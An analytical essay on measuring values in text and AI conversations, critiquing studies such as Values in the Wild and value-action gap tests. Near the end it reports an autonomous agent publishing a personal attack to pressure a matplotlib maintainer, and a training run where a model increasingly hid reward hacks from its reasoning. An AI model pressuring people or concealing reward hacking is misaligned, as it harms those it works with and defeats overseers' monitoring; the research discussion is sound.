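Nakamura and colleagues propose a method for texts whose label the codebook doesn't settle. Instead of choosing one label for an ambiguous text, the researcher calculates the result under every defensible choice. For a simple share, the lower bound counts all the ambiguous texts as "no" and the upper bound counts them all as "yes". Here is an example with 1,000 texts from each of two parties:

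| Party | Clearly tradition | Ambiguous | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 150 | 80 | 15% to 23% |
| Liberal | 100 | 60 | 10% to 16% |

The difference between the parties is smallest if every ambiguous conservative text is labelled "no" and every ambiguous liberal text "yes", at 15 − 16 = −1 point. The opposite labels give 23 − 10 = 13 points. The researcher therefore can't say for certain which party appeals to tradition more, even though the conservative party is well ahead on the clear texts.

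The range is 14 points wide, the sum of the two parties' ambiguous shares, and adding more texts won't narrow it. It is also very cautious, because its ends assume that coders count all of one party's ambiguous texts and none of the other's. If coders counted both parties' ambiguous texts, the difference would be 7 points, and if they counted neither's, it would be 5. But a real codebook might not treat the two parties' texts alike. If the ambiguous conservative texts were about religion and the ambiguous liberal ones about trade unions, for example, a new rule could easily include one kind and exclude the other.

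Researchers need to check only a random sample of the corpus for ambiguity. They use disagreement between several models as a first guess at whether each text in the corpus is ambiguous, then correct that guess with the checked sample, much as DSL corrects labels. If they miss ambiguous texts, the bounds may be too narrow, so Nakamura and colleagues advise treating a text as ambiguous when in doubt, which widens the bounds further.

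They tried this on 4,525 passages about climate change from United Nations speeches, to see which countries present it as a security issue. One speaker called climate change a "grave threat to humankind's survival" but gave the Security Council no role, although the original study's definition required both. The researchers judged 24 of a random sample of 200 passages to be ambiguous. An ordinary regression on the models' labels and DSL both gave fairly precise estimates, but the bounds were wide enough that the sign of an estimate could change. One of the three researchers made the final decision about which passages were ambiguous, and someone else might have decided differently.

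Nakamura and colleagues recommend the bounds only for the ambiguity that remains after researchers have improved the codebook. In the two-party example, a rule that settled half of each party's ambiguous texts would cut the range from 14 points to 7.

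## Large studies that check model labels afterwards

It is hard to have people code a random sample of texts when the texts are private conversations with an AI assistant. A company can instead have a model label all the conversations and then have people check some of the labels. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to find out which values Anthropic's assistant, Claude, expresses in real use.

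Researchers at Anthropic started with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided whether each request called for subjective judgement, as a question about changing careers would but one about the capital of France would not. Removing the requests that didn't left 308,210 conversations, or 44%.

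Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and named the values the assistant expressed, in one to four words each, without a list to choose from. It was instructed to look for places where the assistant helped users achieve what they valued, raised its own considerations, or redirected a request. For example, if a user complains that their role at work doesn't suit them and the assistant suggests reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency". The model named about four values per conversation.

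To protect privacy, the researchers dropped labels that came from only one or a few conversations. That left 3,307 different AI values, which they grouped by similarity into 266 clusters, then 26, then five. Practical values made up 31% of all labels and epistemic values (those about knowledge and reasoning) 22%, followed by social, protective and personal values. The most common labels were "helpfulness", in 23.4% of conversations, "professionalism" (22.9%) and "transparency" (17.4%).

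### Stated and demonstrated values

Huang and colleagues' main prompt covered both the values an assistant demonstrated and the values it stated. For example, an assistant can demonstrate fairness by presenting several sides of a dispute, or it can state that balanced information matters. They also ran a separate prompt that covered only what the assistant explicitly said about its beliefs, preferences or intentions.

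Claude stated at least one value in 91% of conversations where it strongly resisted the user's values, 84% where it reframed them, and 57–59% where it supported them. The stated values were more often ethical or epistemic, such as harm prevention and intellectual honesty. Huang and colleagues suggest that resistance forces the assistant to state priorities that otherwise stay implicit.

That is plausible, since a refusal usually comes with a reason, but the coding rules probably explain part of the difference. Every refusal counted as strong resistance, and the same model assigned both labels, so one sentence about preventing harm could lead it to assign both. The rules for stated values also excluded ordinary politeness and professionalism, which make up much of what a supportive reply expresses. Only behavioural tests can show whether the stated reasons drive the refusals.

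### What the six reviewers checked

Six reviewers checked the model's output on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They were told to think of the values they would have named, then judge whether the model's labels covered these and whether the model inferred too much or too little in its written reasoning.

| Output | Judged acceptable | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI values | 98.8% | ±3.3 points |
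| Stated AI values | 98.8% | ±3.3 points |
| User values | 93.8% | ±5.6 points |
| Response type (support, resistance and so on) | 90.0% | ±6.7 points |

On another 90 conversations, the filter for subjective requests was correct 97.8% of the time. The researchers did not test interrater reliability, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Huang and colleagues later published the study at a conference and reported the same validation.

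For AI values, 98.8% corresponds to 79 of the 80 conversations, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 93% to almost 100%. This is good evidence that the model rarely assigns values that a reader would reject, at least in conversations like these.

Reviewers' approval of a set of labels is not evidence that another coder would have named the same values. Suppose ten values are defensible for a conversation and each coder names four of them. Reviewers would accept any such set, so the approval rate would be 100%. But if coders pick their four at random, two coders will share only 1.6 labels on average.

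The missing codebook makes this problem worse. The labels include both "accuracy" and "precision", and both "technical excellence" and "technical competence", with no rule for choosing between them. The 17.4% for transparency therefore depends partly on how often the model chose that word over "honesty". *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* describes similar difficulties with a list of 3,302 values, where it can be hard to tell what a label such as "legal justice" covers. The list still had 2,940 values after a model merged the most similar labels.

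Figures for the five broad categories are probably more reliable, because when coders choose different near-synonyms, those labels will often belong to the same category. But the researchers clustered the labels, not the passages they were assigned to, so "transparency" goes into the same cluster whether it refers to admitting uncertainty or publishing a company's accounts.

Response type had the lowest approval rate, at 90.0%, and was the only one of the four outputs with a fixed set of options. Reviewers found it hard to separate mild from strong support. The lower rate may reflect a stricter test rather than worse labels, because reviewers can more easily reject a fixed category, while few people would object to "clarity" as a description of a clear answer.

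The choice of conversations also limits what the check can show. People may be more likely to submit feedback when a reply is unusually good or bad, and the model may label such conversations more or less accurately than ordinary ones. Eighty conversations are too few to test rare labels. Some undesirable values, such as "amorality", mostly appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 in the whole corpus. The researchers used these labels to find possible jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and passed them to safety teams. This is a sensible use of unvalidated labels because someone investigates before drawing a conclusion.

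Huang and colleagues had a good reason not to sample the corpus itself, since their privacy rules allowed no person to read those conversations. Privacy doesn't explain why they didn't test agreement, though, because the reviewers were already reading the other 80 conversations.

### Claude as a coder of Claude

Privacy and scale were also why Huang and colleagues used Claude to label conversations with Claude models. They say Claude might be predisposed to find helpfulness, which its training emphasises, but might also label more accurately if it recognises the principles behind the replies. The study can't separate these two effects.

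Their check was poorly suited to finding the first. If Claude applied "helpfulness" too readily, reviewers would still accept the label for almost any useful reply. The instructions could have had the same effect without any bias from training, because they told the model to look for places where the assistant helped the user. The researchers point out that they didn't tell the model it was reading Claude's replies, although it could often have guessed. (The prompt for the subjectivity filter did name Claude.)

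A better test would have Claude, another developer's model and blind human coders label replies from several assistants. If Claude applied the helpfulness label more often than the human coders did to Claude's replies, but not to the others, that would suggest a bias towards its own model family. Comparing Claude with the second model alone wouldn't be enough, since that model might also have been trained to value helpfulness.

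The paper lists further limits. The data cover one assistant for a short period, short English labels may miss cultural differences, and conversations alone can't fully reveal underlying values. The paper defines a value as a consideration that guides the model's response, which is close to an operative value, but it measured expressed values.

### Whose value is in a prayer?

If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, "religious devotion" could be Claude's value under the study's definition, because devotion guides the wording. Huang and colleagues doubt that this means Claude holds the value. They argue that writing the prayer implies some acceptance, since Claude refuses content it strongly disagrees with, but they distinguish going along with a request from endorsing a view.

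Acceptance in this sense is very weak evidence of what the assistant itself contributed. An assistant that writes a prayer for one user and a humanist funeral speech for the next accepts both, so the label "religious devotion" mainly describes what the first user wanted. An unrequested line about tolerance would be better evidence.

The study's prompts handle this problem inconsistently, because the prompt for stated values excludes text that is only as value-laden as the user's directions require, but the main prompt does not. In one published example from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, a user wants shorter titles for products such as artificial cakes. The main prompt labeled the assistant's values as "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence", while the prompt for stated values produced no labels.

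The model also gave that user the labels "clarity" and "efficiency". Huang and colleagues call such a match "mirroring" and found it in 20.1% of supportive conversations where the user expressed a value. They ask whether mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy (excessive agreement with users). In this example, the assistant was following an instruction to write clearly and briefly, so the match is neither.

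The same problem affects comparisons between models. Claude 3 Opus strongly supported users' values in 43.8% of conversations, compared with 27.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But people often used Opus for academic papers and fiction, and the reviewers had noticed that the labelling model chose "strong support" too often for persuasive text written on request. In the main sample, Opus still scored higher when the researchers compared only creative writing (58.7% against 40.2%), though its users may have asked for different kinds of stories.

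A codebook could have separate categories for the values in the requested text, the values the user expresses, and the values the assistant adds. The prayer would then count as religious devotion in the first category, without anyone having to decide what Claude believes.

### An alpha of 0.95 from label checking

Checking a model's labels can also produce a high reliability coefficient. In *LLM Use for Mental Health*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to label 12 values, including privacy, autonomy and trust, in social media posts about using chatbots for mental health. Two researchers independently checked 162 labelled instances from 100 posts, and the team reports an alpha of 0.95 for user values. The European Commission's trained experts reached only 0.546 for ten values.

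The Commission's experts, however, coded blind. Li and colleagues counted the model's label as correct only if both researchers accepted it, and otherwise recorded the human label as the opposite of the model's. Requiring two approvals makes this a fairly strict check of whether a label is defensible, but the human labels still came from the model's answers.

The resulting alpha is close to an approval rate. If the 12 values were equally common and each rejection counted as a different value, seven rejections out of 162 would give an alpha of 0.95. The same seven rejections could give an alpha of about −0.02 if the researchers recorded each result as "accept" or "reject" and entered "accept" for the model every time. The coefficient changes because alpha's chance correction assumes that coders choose labels independently, which they didn't do here.

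The check also covers only labels that the model assigned, so it can't show how many values the model missed. An alpha of 0.95 from label checking means that the reviewers found little to object to, though the same alpha from blind coding would be extraordinary for values.

### How a suggestion changes the labels

Reviewers may also accept a label they wouldn't have thought of themselves. This is called anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured it in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. The main texts were 200 quotes from New York discussions about vaccines and community support, with 20 possible labels. Five people coded each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

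| Result | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Share that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the suggestions, including one that disclosed that they came from AI. The last two rows compare no suggestions with a plain list. A researcher who used the assisted labels would conclude that people often based their vaccine decisions on data, although unaided coders rarely saw this reason in the quotes.

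Some of the increase might be an improvement, because suggestions can also point out labels that people missed. But other workers saw suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and their labels moved towards Llama's, raising its F1 from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models agreed less well with each other (F1 = 0.62). If suggestions only helped people find the right labels, both groups should have ended up with much the same ones, but each group seems to have moved towards the model it saw.

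The effect also appears among experts. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts label paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India, using a list of 20 topics. Each expert coded one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's labels visible. Average kappa between expert and model was 0.44 without the labels and 0.72 with them. Kappa was higher with the labels for all four interviews, by 0.09 to 0.48. With so few experts, the average gain is imprecise.

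The experts worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, while the crowd workers were no faster, partly because they had an extra question to answer. Speed is a good reason to use suggestions when producing labels, but not when testing the model that made the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that showing several coders the same suggestions raises the agreement among them, so a high alpha between two assisted coders may only show that both followed the model.

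Neither experiment involved values or a simple choice between accepting and rejecting. Huang and colleagues' reviewers may have been less susceptible because they had to think of their own values first. Recording those values before seeing the model's would have shown how much they changed their minds.

### Studies from 2026

Anthropic's follow-up, *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026), fixed one of the main weaknesses. The researchers condensed the 3,307 values by hand into a list of 339. Claude then marked each value as present or absent in each of 309,815 conversations, making about 105 million decisions. The sample covered three Claude models and 20 languages equally.

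The team summarised the labels as four axes, such as warmth versus rigour. After adjusting for task, topic and the user's values, these axes accounted for about 15% of the variation between conversations. The adjustment should reduce the prayer problem, since it removes some differences in what users request. But the main values at the warm end are "warmth", "positivity", "positive framing" and "encouragement". A coder who marks one of these will probably mark the others, so the axis may partly reflect overlapping labels rather than a pattern in Claude's behaviour.

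According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, and Anthropic checked them through manual review and a test on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. Translation is a good test for this study because a model that finds more warmth in a Hindi text than in its faithful English translation is responding to the language rather than the content. Anthropic doesn't rule out that some of this bias remains.

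Bias between models is also a concern, because Sonnet 4.6 labeled its own replies and was one of the three models under study. The models' average positions were at most 0.24 standard deviations from the overall mean, so even a slight tendency to rate its own replies as warmer could affect the comparison. Anthropic points out that the profiles match impressions of the models, such as that Sonnet 4.6 is warm and Opus 4.7 hedges. This is some evidence for the averages, especially where the impressions come from users. But as The Decoder notes, agreement with the company's own descriptions isn't an independent check, and it can't validate labels for single conversations.

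*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) estimates how often ChatGPT users face conflicts between values. GPT-4o-mini searched 10,000 opening requests from WildChat for people seeking advice and scored the relevance of Schwartz's 19 values. It classified 92 requests (0.9%) as seeking advice, with a 95% interval of 0.75% to 1.13%. That interval covers only sampling error. If the model wrongly selected just 0.5% of the requests that weren't seeking advice, about 50 of the 92 would be mistakes.

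OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) tested value descriptions differently, and didn't use conversations from deployment. The researchers collected people's reasons for preferring some model responses to others and turned them into scoring criteria. The resulting scores predicted human rankings that the researchers hadn't used to build them. This is stronger evidence than approval of a label, because the predictions could have been wrong. It shows that the criteria capture something about people's preferences, but not that two coders would find the same values in a response.

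Anthropic built tests of value trade-offs from the earlier study's 3,307 values. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) adapts that study's prompt to a fixed set of 15 values and includes written instructions for human verification. A proper agreement test is much easier with such a short list.

### How to code the 80 conversations blind

Huang and colleagues could have obtained an agreement coefficient from the same 80 conversations by changing the order of the work.

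1. Write a codebook with a short, closed list of values, perhaps the 26 middle-level clusters, and a rule for requested content. Try it out on other conversations.
2. Have two people independently mark each value as present or absent in all 80 conversations, without seeing the model's labels or reasoning.
3. Have Claude code the same conversations with the same codebook.
4. For each value, calculate alpha between the two people and between each person and Claude.
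5. Only then show the people Claude's labels, and record which ones they accept and which of their own they would change.

The last step would give an approval rate for the same conversations, so the researchers could compare it directly with blind agreement.

The closed list needs testing too. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reduced open-ended value labels to 60 clusters, and four of five annotators proposed the same final taxonomy. That is encouraging, but people who agree on a list can still apply it differently. To keep free-text labels, researchers could have both coders write their own, have someone who doesn't know who wrote each label sort them into clusters, and then calculate alpha.

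At ten minutes per conversation, the blind coding would take two people about 27 hours in total. If each coder finds a value in 16 of the 80 conversations, and 12 of those are the same, kappa is 0.69, with a 95% interval from about 0.49 to 0.89. This interval is too wide to show whether the labels meet the customary thresholds, but it would rule out agreement near chance. Under Krippendorff's rule of five chance agreements, 80 conversations are enough only for values that each coder finds in at least a quarter of them. The five broad categories might qualify, but far more conversations would be necessary for most single values. WildChat could supply them without anyone reading private conversations with Claude.

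## Do expressed values show what guides behaviour?

Suppose two people and Claude coded those 80 conversations blind and agreed on every label. The researchers would then know which values readers find in the replies. Most people who read such a study also want to know which considerations affect what the assistant does. They would have to infer that the values a text expresses guide its author, and even a perfect alpha is no evidence for that inference.

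The inference can fail because many things besides the value can produce the same text.

| What else can produce the text | In a person | In an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | A candidate praises farming at an agricultural show | It brings up tradition with a user who has mentioned church |
| Role | A defence lawyer pleads for mercy | It follows a shop's instruction to recommend thrift |
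| Genre | A funeral speech praises loyalty | Its draft of a cover letter expresses ambition |
| Requested content | A speechwriter writes for a minister | A user asks for a prayer |
| Strategic speech | A company that dislikes a new rule appeals to consumers' freedom | An agent appeals to fairness to get its own work accepted |
| Rationalization after the fact | The buyer of a fast car explains how safe it is | It picks an answer and then writes a reason that played no part |

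How strongly a label suggests that an author holds a value depends on how much more likely people who hold it are to write the text than people who don't. Suppose 90% of people who care about loyalty would praise it in a funeral speech, and so would 85% of people who don't. If we thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance the speaker cared about loyalty, the speech should raise that only to 51%. Now suppose 20% of people who care about loyalty would express it in an unrequested remark that annoys the audience, and only 2% of other people would. That remark should raise the probability from 50% to 91%, although coders would give both texts the same label.

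The inference from silence is no safer, since a value can guide someone who never mentions it.

### Values and behaviour in people

Psychologists have studied the link between values and behaviour for decades, mostly by comparing people's answers to questionnaires with reports of what they do. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) chose everyday behaviours that should express each of the ten basic values, and checked whether people who rated a value as important performed the matching behaviours more often. The link was strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

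Counts of value labels may be a poor guide to behaviour. Societal security was the most common value in the European Commission's collection, and benevolence ranked high in the Russian posts, but both belong to the group of values whose importance to a person has little to do with how that person behaves.

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms weaken the link between some values and behaviour. Nearly everyone visits a sick parent, whether they rank benevolence first or tenth, so a visit is poor evidence of how highly someone ranks it. No norm requires skydiving, so the people who do it are mostly those who like excitement. If so, benevolence may still motivate people, but the norm would have produced much of the same behaviour without it.

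*Are Value–Behavior Relations Stronger Than Previously Thought?* describes the usual correlations between values and behaviour as weak to moderate, but reports that they are stronger among people to whom the value matters more. This held even for spending on clothes and shoes, which depends heavily on circumstances. A value label doesn't record how much the value matters to the person. Researchers often use how frequently someone mentions a value as a substitute, but a politician may mention security in every speech because the party's pollsters recommended it.

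Even a sincere and important value doesn't determine how someone will act. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of electric cars. People who care about nature will want one if they believe it is better for the environment, and dislike it if they believe the opposite. The researchers tested this in an online experiment with 1,724 people. They described a behaviour neutrally, as serving a value, or as hindering it, then asked participants what they thought of it and whether they would do it. Participants' beliefs about the behaviour strongly affected how closely their values predicted their answers, and determined whether the relationship was positive or negative.

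So a correct label of "security" on a speech about driverless cars would leave the speaker's vote open. Someone who thinks that software drives better than people will vote for the cars for the sake of security, and someone who fears hackers will vote against them for the same reason. A researcher who wants to predict the vote has to code the belief as well as the value. (Ponizovskiy and colleagues measured attitudes and intentions, so how far this carries over to actual conduct is less certain.)

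Conversely, different values can lead to the same act. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues discuss behaviours that some people perform for one value and others for the opposing one in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (2019). The two relationships cancel out, so the behaviour seems unrelated to values even though it may depend on them for everyone.

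Their own study tried to measure values in the moment. For a week, 374 people reported seven times a day what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them during it. Across the 9,416 reported acts, the researchers found meaningful links between values and activities. This method gets closer to operative values than a questionnaire about life in general does. But the participants still reported their own reasons, and someone who has just spent an hour helping a colleague may report benevolence when the real motive was to avoid other work.

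Sagiv and Roccas (2021) write in *How Do Values Affect Behavior?* that relatively little is known about how values lead to behaviour. They group the possible mechanisms under accessibility, interpretation and control. The experiment on beliefs fits best under interpretation.

Most of this research relied on private questionnaires. Politicians giving speeches and people posting publicly have more reason to please an audience, so values coded from such texts probably predict behaviour less well than these studies suggest.

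### Party manifestos and later policy

Researchers can sometimes compare political texts with behaviour, because some parties get the chance to do what they wrote. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), Robert Thomson and colleagues checked over 20,000 pledges from 12 countries. Many parties that entered government were highly likely to keep their pledges, and those that governed alone kept the most.

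A pledge is much easier to check than a value. If a party promises to hire 5,000 police officers, we can check whether it did. If 12% of its manifesto's sentences express security, that figure doesn't predict any particular policy. The party might hire police, raise pensions or close a border, and each would fit a broad enough definition of security.

A researcher could compare the 12% with the share of the budget that later goes to police and defence. But earlier commitments determine most of a budget, and coalition partners and wars affect the rest. The comparison also excludes opposition parties, which have no budget. A fair test would use changes in spending under parties that governed, and would code what a party promises to do separately from what it merely praises.

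A party may also keep a promise for reasons unrelated to the value it expresses. Suppose a party's leaders don't care about tradition, but they promise to restore old churches because their voters do, and keep the promise to avoid losing those votes. The manifesto correctly predicted the policy, but the leaders were guided by re-election rather than tradition. For forecasting policy, this difference matters only if the voters stop valuing tradition.

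### What models choose after stating a value

Researchers have made the same comparison with language models by asking a model about its values and then having it choose an action. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) introduced a test of this kind called ValueActionLens. It combines 12 countries, 11 topics such as health and religion, and 56 values from Schwartz's work, which gives 7,392 cases. For each case, a language model wrote one action that agrees with the value and one that goes against it.

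The seven tested models first rated how much they agreed with the value in that country and context, then chose between the two actions in a separate task. The researchers used eight versions of each prompt and averaged the answers. The table shows the results for four of the models. The approximate kappas are derived from the published F1 scores and mismatch counts.

| Model | Agreed with the value, chose the action against it | Disagreed with the value, chose the action for it | All mismatches | F1 | Kappa |
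|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Shen and colleagues emphasize the F1 scores and call the gaps substantial. But their F1 measures only how well the "disagree" answers match, and the models agreed with most values. The mismatch rates imply that models act as they claim about 85% of the time, which overstates the relationship because it ignores chance agreement. The kappas, which correct for this, suggest a moderate relationship for most of these models and very little for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

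In almost all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's mismatches, the model rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it, while in most of Claude Sonnet 4's, the model endorsed a value and then chose an action that did not express it.

Some of the mismatches between stated values and chosen actions may not be real. In one example, set in a workplace in India, a model disagreed with "social power" but chose an action in which a team leader makes decisions, delegates tasks and keeps people to deadlines. That describes ordinary management, and a person could choose it without wanting to dominate others. In another, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticize members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, "rather than showing unwavering support". Many loyal people would also criticize members of their own group when they disagreed with them.

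In both examples, the supposed gap depends on whether the action was correctly labelled as expressing or rejecting the value. The researchers had 27 people check 90 of the actions, and the majority judged 88% of them correct. An error rate of 12% isn't far below the rate of mismatches, so faulty labels could account for a good part of the gap. One of the researchers searched the mismatches for potential harms and classified 480 of about 7,100 as risks, mostly discrimination, but no second coder checked these labels.

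*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared stated values with choices in 3,000 situations from requests for advice on Reddit. Ten models and 55 people took a standard value questionnaire and then chose responses to the situations. Each response expressed one of Schwartz's ten values. The correlation between the values in the questionnaire and those in the choices was 0.4 for people and 0.3 for models.

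By this measure, models are almost as consistent as people. However, the ten models made almost identical choices, with correlations near 1.0, whereas correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The low figure for models is therefore closer to one finding than to ten independent ones. It may also be low for the same reason that the results for benevolence are weak in people. If training has taught every model to give the same advice, there are no differences in conduct for their differing questionnaire answers to predict.

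*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that what models say matches their stated values no better when they reason about those values first. In 4,941 scenarios, models stated their values, reasoned about the situation and wrote what they would say in it. Both commercial and open models often wrote dialogue that did not match their stated values.

A mismatch in any of these tests can also occur because the model fails to recognize the value involved. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* points out that a model has to recognize a value in a situation before anyone can test whether it follows that value. A model that classifies concern for strangers as benevolence instead of universalism may endorse universalism and then choose the "wrong" action without any conflict between the endorsement and the action.

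The more basic weakness is that the actions in all three studies are text. A model that picks "I make decisions for my family about which health care provider to visit" has no family, and nothing happens to anyone as a result. The prompt may even lead it to guess what a typical Nigerian or American would do. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that forced choices and single replies may oversimplify real decisions. The tests measure the consistency between two kinds of answer. If the answers conflict, at least one must be a poor guide to the model's conduct, but both could be poor guides even if they agree.

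### Rankings from dilemmas

A questionnaire lets a model endorse everything. Dilemmas force it to give up one value for another, which is closer to Schwartz's theory, where behaviour results from trade-offs between values. Researchers can collect many such choices and turn them into a ranking. The usual method gives each value a strength, s, chosen so that it fits the choices as well as possible:

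probability of choosing A over B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If a model sides with honesty over kindness in 75 of 100 dilemmas, honesty gets three times the strength of kindness.

Such rankings depend heavily on which dilemmas the test's writers include. Suppose a model chooses honesty over kindness in 90% of dilemmas about medical diagnoses but in only 30% of those about a friend's haircut. With 75 medical dilemmas and 25 haircuts, it chooses honesty 75% of the time. With 25 medical dilemmas and 75 haircuts, it chooses honesty 45% of the time, so kindness ranks higher even though the model behaves the same way in both tests. A ranking of "honesty over kindness" therefore means little without a description of the stakes, and reporting the two kinds of dilemma separately would be more useful.

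Models can also easily recognise invented dilemmas, such as those about a runaway trolley or a dying child, as tests of their ethics. Their training data may include the approved answers.

### Agents that act

Language models now also work as agents that send messages, change files and take other actions, so researchers can study what they do as well as what they answer. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran simulations in which agents built on models from six developers could misbehave, and reported what its researchers found when they deliberately looked for serious failures. Agents in a simulation take a series of steps toward a goal, and their messages and edits have consequences within the simulated world. Their actions are better evidence of conduct than answers to multiple-choice questions, though the agents may still detect that the setting is artificial. A search for failures can show that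 a model is capable of a behaviour, but not how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary work.

Anthropic also cites a case outside the laboratory. An autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used graph-drawing library, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into changing his decision.

Here the text was itself the action. Suppose a post of this kind accuses a maintainer of unfairness and praises open collaboration. Coders would correctly label it "fairness" and "openness", and they might agree on both. But they could not tell from the wording alone that the post was a means of pressure. They would also have to know that its author's code had just been rejected.

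### The shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

A model's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers, could be better evidence of what guides its behaviour than the answer is, because it has no obvious audience and often contains considerations that never reach the user. But a case from Google suggests that training can make the reasoning unreliable too.

In reward hacking, a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that recognizes the test questions and returns stored answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage on reward hacking from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

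During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of hacks also increased by 26%, from 100 to 126. Hacks that the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and those it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A researcher who measured cheating by counting the telltale words would have reported a decline, although cheating had increased.

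In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Even at the end of the run, nearly two-thirds of the hacks still appeared in the reasoning, so people who read it would have caught most of them. They couldn't have identified the rest from the text.

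Google's example concerns shortcuts, not values such as honesty or benevolence. The same thing could plausibly happen with values, because developers train assistants partly on how their replies read. Training that rewards honest-sounding text will produce more of it, but may not make the assistant behave more honestly.

### Evidence that coders can't supply

Better agreement between coders would not have helped Google's researchers, because two coders with an excellent codebook would have correctly agreed that the reasoning in a silent hack contains no mention of hacking.

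Measurement error weakens correlations, so more reliable labels help up to a point. Suppose the true correlation between how often people express a value and how often they act on it is 0.30, and that researchers can measure the actions without error. Raising the reliability of the labels from 0.50 to 1 would raise the observed correlation from about 0.21 to 0.30. It would not rise further, because better labels make the estimate more accurate without changing the relationship itself.

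Researchers can test whether a stated reason guides a choice by changing the facts behind it. Suppose an assistant recommends the train for 100 different journeys and cites lower emissions each time. The researchers rewrite the requests so that the coach has lower emissions than the train, and change nothing else. If the assistant switches to the coach in 80 cases, emissions clearly affect its choice. If it switches in five, and four recommendations change anyway when the original requests are rerun, it probably recommends trains for some other reason. The experiment with 1,724 people similarly changed what participants believed about an act, so it shows more about cause and effect than a correlation does.

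Researchers can also edit a model's reasoning and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* reports that interventions on the reasoning improved the match between values and dialogue less reliably than checking and rewriting the finished dialogue. This fits the idea that the reasoning has only a limited influence on what the model writes next. It's weak evidence, though, because rewriting the text that the researchers score is an easier way to improve the match than intervening a step earlier.

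Choices that require a sacrifice help show what guides behaviour because they are hard to explain by audience or genre. A person can praise generosity without giving any money away. *Self-presentation and values* reports that people's values predict their decisions in economic games and how altruistic others consider them, but that the strength of the link depends on how much those people conform to social norms.

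To test whether a value guides an AI agent's behaviour, researchers have to design tasks in which acting on that value has a downside for the agent. For example, an agent that praises transparency could discover a mistake of its own that nobody else would notice, where reporting it means failing the assignment. A single report might be due to luck or to the agent recognising the test. Reporting such mistakes in accounting, programming and customer service, whether or not the instructions mention honesty, would be fairly strong evidence that transparency guides its behaviour.

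Measuring a model's internal activity could, in principle, reveal considerations that never appear in its text. For example, researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from this activity whether the model is processing something related to honesty. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Researchers therefore also have to strengthen or weaken that activity and check whether the model's choices change.

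Probes don't get rid of the coding problem either. Someone has to label the examples used to train an honesty probe, and if they confuse honesty with politeness, the probe will reproduce the mistake.

### Values as patterns of conduct

All of this assumes that there is something behind the behaviour for the text to reveal. Some people think instead that to value honesty is just to behave honestly across a wide range of situations, and that there is no further fact about what guides someone. Revealed preference, a related idea in economics, identifies what people prefer with what they choose.

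Psychology offers some support. Skimina and colleagues distinguish a value trait, which is the general importance of a value to a person, from a value state, which is its importance during a particular act. They compare value traits to personality traits, whose role becomes visible in behaviour aggregated over many occasions. Single acts are a poor test of such a disposition, as a standard formula for averages shows:

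reliability of an average of n acts = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

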